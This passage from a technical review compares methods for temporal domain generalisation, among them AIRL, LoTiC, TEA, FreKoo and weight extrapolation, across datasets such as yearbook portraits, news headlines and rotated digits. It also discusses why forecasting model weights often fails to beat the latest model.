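| CLEAR | 69.0% | 71.0% (CORAL) | 73.0% | 13% |

AIRL's gain over ERM in percentage points is far larger on the rotated digits than on either natural dataset, but ERM already classifies most yearbook portraits correctly, which leaves less room to improve. AIRL cuts ERM's error rate by about the same proportion on the yearbook portraits as on Circle, and by a larger proportion than on Circle-Hard. The rotated digits therefore account for most of the apparent difference between constructed and natural drift.

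The comparison also has weaknesses. DRAIN, DDA and TKNets forecast only the next domain, so Pham and colleagues used the same forecast for all five targets, which handicaps these methods most when drift is fast. LSSAE failed to converge on the image datasets and scored 33% on the digits. Despite its handicap, DDA had a higher average than AIRL on the digits, although Pham and colleagues describe AIRL as best on every dataset and measure.

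CLEAR has only ten domains, so there was only one split, with five source domains. CORAL, which ignores the order of the domains, achieved about half of AIRL's gain. AIRL's alignment loss is adapted from CORAL's, so some of AIRL's gain may come from aligning features rather than from forecasting.

Cai and colleagues used a faster rotation, 18 degrees per step, and pretrained image models with 86 million and about 300 million parameters. On five unseen domains, their method, LoTiC, had an error of 8.6% with the smaller model and 7.3% with the larger one. The best competing methods had roughly twice the error, at 18.7% and 15.5%.

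Extrapolating didn't always help, even on this constructed drift. Cai and colleagues adapted DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo to forecast the weights of an adapter. With the smaller model, the three methods had errors of 62%, 61% and 29%, all worse than ERM's 20%. With the larger model, all three ran out of memory.

### A reality check

In 2022, Yao, Choi and colleagues released Wild-Time, a benchmark of datasets whose drift comes from real changes over time. They tested thirteen existing approaches, including methods for domain generalisation and continual learning, and found that performance dropped by about 20% on average from the training period to later data. None of the methods closed the gap, but most were general-purpose methods that did not forecast a model's future weights.

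Madaan, Chopra and Cho (*Temporal Generalization*, 2025) tested simple forecasts of this kind on larger models. They used four Wild-Time datasets: yearbook portraits, news headlines to sort by topic, scientific paper titles to sort by subject, and satellite images to sort by land use. They tested each model on the next three to ten years, depending on the dataset. They also trained language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters on monthly news collections from 2012 to 2016, for language modelling and summarisation, and tested them up to twelve months ahead.

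A better forecast could have helped considerably. On future summarisation data, a model that was no longer updated had a *perplexity* about 30% higher than one updated every month. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

At each time step, they continued training the previous model on the new data alone, which left a series of saved models with weights θ₁, …, θ_t. They then compared several ways to choose weights for the future:

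- *Latest model*: use θ_t unchanged.
- *Averaging*: take a weighted average of the past models.
- *Downscaling*: multiply all the latest weights by a number slightly below 1, to make the model less confident.
- *Taylor extrapolation*: continue the latest change, using θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}), where α sets the size of the step.

The first three are forms of interpolation, if a model with all-zero weights counts as a past model. Taylor extrapolation can go beyond anything seen so far.

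Madaan and colleagues aimed to tune these methods without future data, by choosing the setting that would have worked best on present data if applied one step earlier. The table shows average accuracy on future data and includes two more baselines. ERM trains on all past data together. EWC trains on one domain at a time and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier domains.

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
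|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Downscaling | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Averaging | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Taylor extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| ERM | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% |

No method consistently beat the latest model. EWC was slightly ahead on portraits and ERM on satellite images, while extrapolation did worse than the latest model on all four datasets. (For satellite images, the paper lists a worst-case accuracy for extrapolation that is higher than its average, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.)

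The news tasks gave similar results. For summarisation over the next two years, perplexity was 7.58 with the latest model, 9.27 with extrapolation and 7.56 with downscaling. Madaan and colleagues also tried learning one typical change from the whole history, with and without a multiplier that depended on the horizon, but neither version beat the latest model.

### Why a step forward can hurt

A simple calculation shows how extrapolation can fail even when there is a real trend. Suppose a weight moves by v at every step, and training adds an independent random error with standard deviation s each time. As a forecast of the next value, the latest one is a step behind and has a mean squared error of v² + s². Extrapolating by a full step removes the lag, but the forecast 2θ_t − θ_{t−1} has a noise variance of 5s². It therefore pays only if v is more than twice s. The best step size is

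α = (v² − s²) / (v² + 2s²)

For v = 2s, this is a half step. For v = s, it is zero, so the latest weight is already the best choice. If there is no trend, it is −½, which means averaging the last two weights.

Madaan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tuned α on future summarisation data to see whether better tuning could make the method work. The best α changed over time, was often below one and was sometimes negative.

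Neural networks add a further problem, because different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, a network that outputs max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b) computes the same function for (a, b) = (1, 3) as for (3, 1). If training moves from the first pair to the second, extrapolating by repeating that step gives (5, −1), which is a different function, even though the data has not changed.

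Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data whose true coefficients followed a cubic curve over time. Taylor extrapolation worked well for linear regression, where the data determine the weights, but poorly for a neural network trained on the same data. Starting each model's training from the previous model's weights instead of from scratch keeps successive weights closer together, and it improved both interpolation and extrapolation in their language-modelling experiments. Extrapolation still didn't beat the latest model.

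Madaan and colleagues didn't test DRAIN or Koodos. They judged that such methods require too much computation for large models and need more time steps than some datasets have. Their finding therefore applies to simple ways of combining saved models when the learner can't go back to old data.

### Papers that report gains

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 report gains on some of the same datasets. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) use a forecast but stay within the range of past models. Their method, TEA, has four steps.

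1. It trains one base model on all source domains.
2. Starting from this model, it trains on one domain at a time, from the latest back to the earliest, and penalises large changes. This produces one expert model per domain.
3. It finds the main directions in which the experts' weights differ from the base model, and forecasts where a future model would lie along those directions.
4. It averages the experts, giving more weight to those near the forecast.

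In the terms of Madaan and colleagues, this is interpolation. TEA beat ERM on all six datasets in the table below.

| Dataset | ERM | DiWA | GI | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5% | 95.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 92.1% | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Satellite images | 59.8% | 60.8% | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| CLEAR, 10 classes | 81.2% | 81.2% | 71.3% | 83.2% |
| CLEAR, 100 classes | 63.2% | 64.7% | 51.1% | 67.0% |
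| Headlines | 71.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% |

DiWA averages the weights of several models without using the order of the domains. On the yearbook dataset, it achieves almost all of TEA's gain over ERM, so forecasting can explain only a small part of that gain. GI, an extrapolating method from 2021, gives the network time as an input and trains it so that its predictions stay good a small step forward in time. GI has the best average on yearbook but does worse than ERM on the other five datasets.

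LoTiC comes closer to answering the criticisms of Madaan and colleagues. Cai and colleagues also argue that weights learned separately for each domain don't form a smooth path, because different weights can describe the same update. They therefore train all domains together and write the update to each weight matrix as

ΔW(t) = B · exp(tG) · A

The small matrix that changes over time is exp(tG), and in the experiments G contains 64 numbers. An accompanying theorem gives conditions under which training keeps ordinary adapters close to a shared pair A and B, but it doesn't bound the error on future domains.

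LoTiC beat one of its baselines in nine of ten tests on natural data. That baseline updates a single adapter from each domain to the next, similar to how Madaan and colleagues produced their latest model.

| Data and pretrained model | Updated domain by domain | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, DINOv2-B | 11.7% error | 9.3% |
| Yearbook, DINOv2-L | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| Headlines, DistilBERT | 29.1% | 28.4% |
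| Headlines, Qwen3 | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Headlines, LLaMA-3 | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Paper titles, DistilBERT | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Paper titles, Qwen3 | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| Paper titles, LLaMA-3 | 41.8% | 42.6% |

In the other two tests, a model had to write the next sentence of a news story. LoTiC raised the overlap with the real sentence from 10.7 to 13.0 for Qwen3 and from 11.5 to 14.3 for LLaMA-3, on a scale from 0 to 100.

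These results don't contradict the earlier study, because LoTiC learns its rule during training, with access to all past data, instead of extrapolating from finished models. The form of the rule also matters. On the yearbook dataset with DINOv2-B, the version of LoTiC with a recurrent network did worse than updating one adapter from domain to domain.

### Why results differ

Whether extrapolation helps seems to depend more on how regular the drift is than on whether it is natural. Yu and colleagues tested FreKoo on evenly spaced domains from several natural datasets. On electricity market records, FreKoo had an error of 9.2%, compared with 23.0% for a model trained on all past data together. On data about household appliances' energy use, the average error fell from 10.2 to 4.0. Electricity use follows daily and seasonal cycles, the kind of pattern FreKoo is designed to find.

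The gains were smaller for predicting the popularity of online news, whose future topics depend partly on events that haven't happened yet. FreKoo lowered the error from 33.8% to 32.3%. DRAIN and LSSAE did worse than the model that ignored time, with errors of 38.3% and 38.8%.

Even a simple rotation is hard to forecast if the method assumes the wrong kind of regularity. On crescents rotating at evenly spaced time steps, DRAIN had an error of 3.2%, compared with 22.4% for training on all past data. When the time steps were irregular and the future times arbitrary, DRAIN's error was 53.2%, compared with 13.5% for training on all past data. FreKoo++, which handles irregular times, had an error of 1.3% in that setting.

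Natural drift can also change direction. Pham and colleagues trained once on the first half of the yearbook data and tested over increasingly long periods. Average accuracy fell and then rose, whereas on the rotated digits it only fell.

The number of domains is a less convincing explanation. Having few domains does limit what a method can learn. The four years of headlines that Cai and colleagues used for training contain only three transitions, which many different rules could fit. But more time steps help only if the changes between them have something in common. The monthly news data of Madaan and colleagues covered about sixty months, and extrapolation still did worse than the latest model. AIRL gained more points on CLEAR, with five source domains, than on the yearbook, with at least 42.

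Tuning on future data can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries thirty equally good settings, and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the thirty will appear about one point better than it is, which is larger than some of the gains on natural data. Madaan and colleagues criticise earlier work on these grounds. They note that Time Vectors, a 2024 method that successfully extrapolates language models, uses unlabelled future data and tunes its settings on labelled future data. They also call the choice of settings for DRAIN and Koodos non-transparent.

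This objection applies less to the newer results. Cai and colleagues chose settings on held-out data from the source domains and reported the final model from each training run, rather than the one that did best on future data. Pham and colleagues also took their validation data from the source domains.

Baselines may matter just as much, because the same simple method gets very different scores in different studies. The next table shows accuracy on future yearbook portraits.

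| Study | ERM | Updated domain by domain | Method that uses a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 90.8% | 87.0% | 93.1% (AIRL) |
| Yu and colleagues | 91.4% | 89.0% | 94.6% (FreKoo++) |
| Cai and colleagues, DINOv2-B | 86.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% (LoTiC) |
| Liu and colleagues | 88.5% | – | 96.0% (TEA) |
| Madaan and colleagues | 92.1% | 92.6% | 81.8% (Taylor) |

The studies differ in their test years and in some cases their networks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Pham and colleagues and Madaan and colleagues both used small four-layer convolutional networks and tested a model that they updated from domain to domain, but it scored 87.0% in one study and 92.6% in the other. That 5.6-point difference is more than twice AIRL's gain over ERM.

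The standard deviations in these papers measure how much results vary across training runs with different random seeds. Every run uses the same history and the same future, so a small standard deviation doesn't show that the method would have forecast a different future well.
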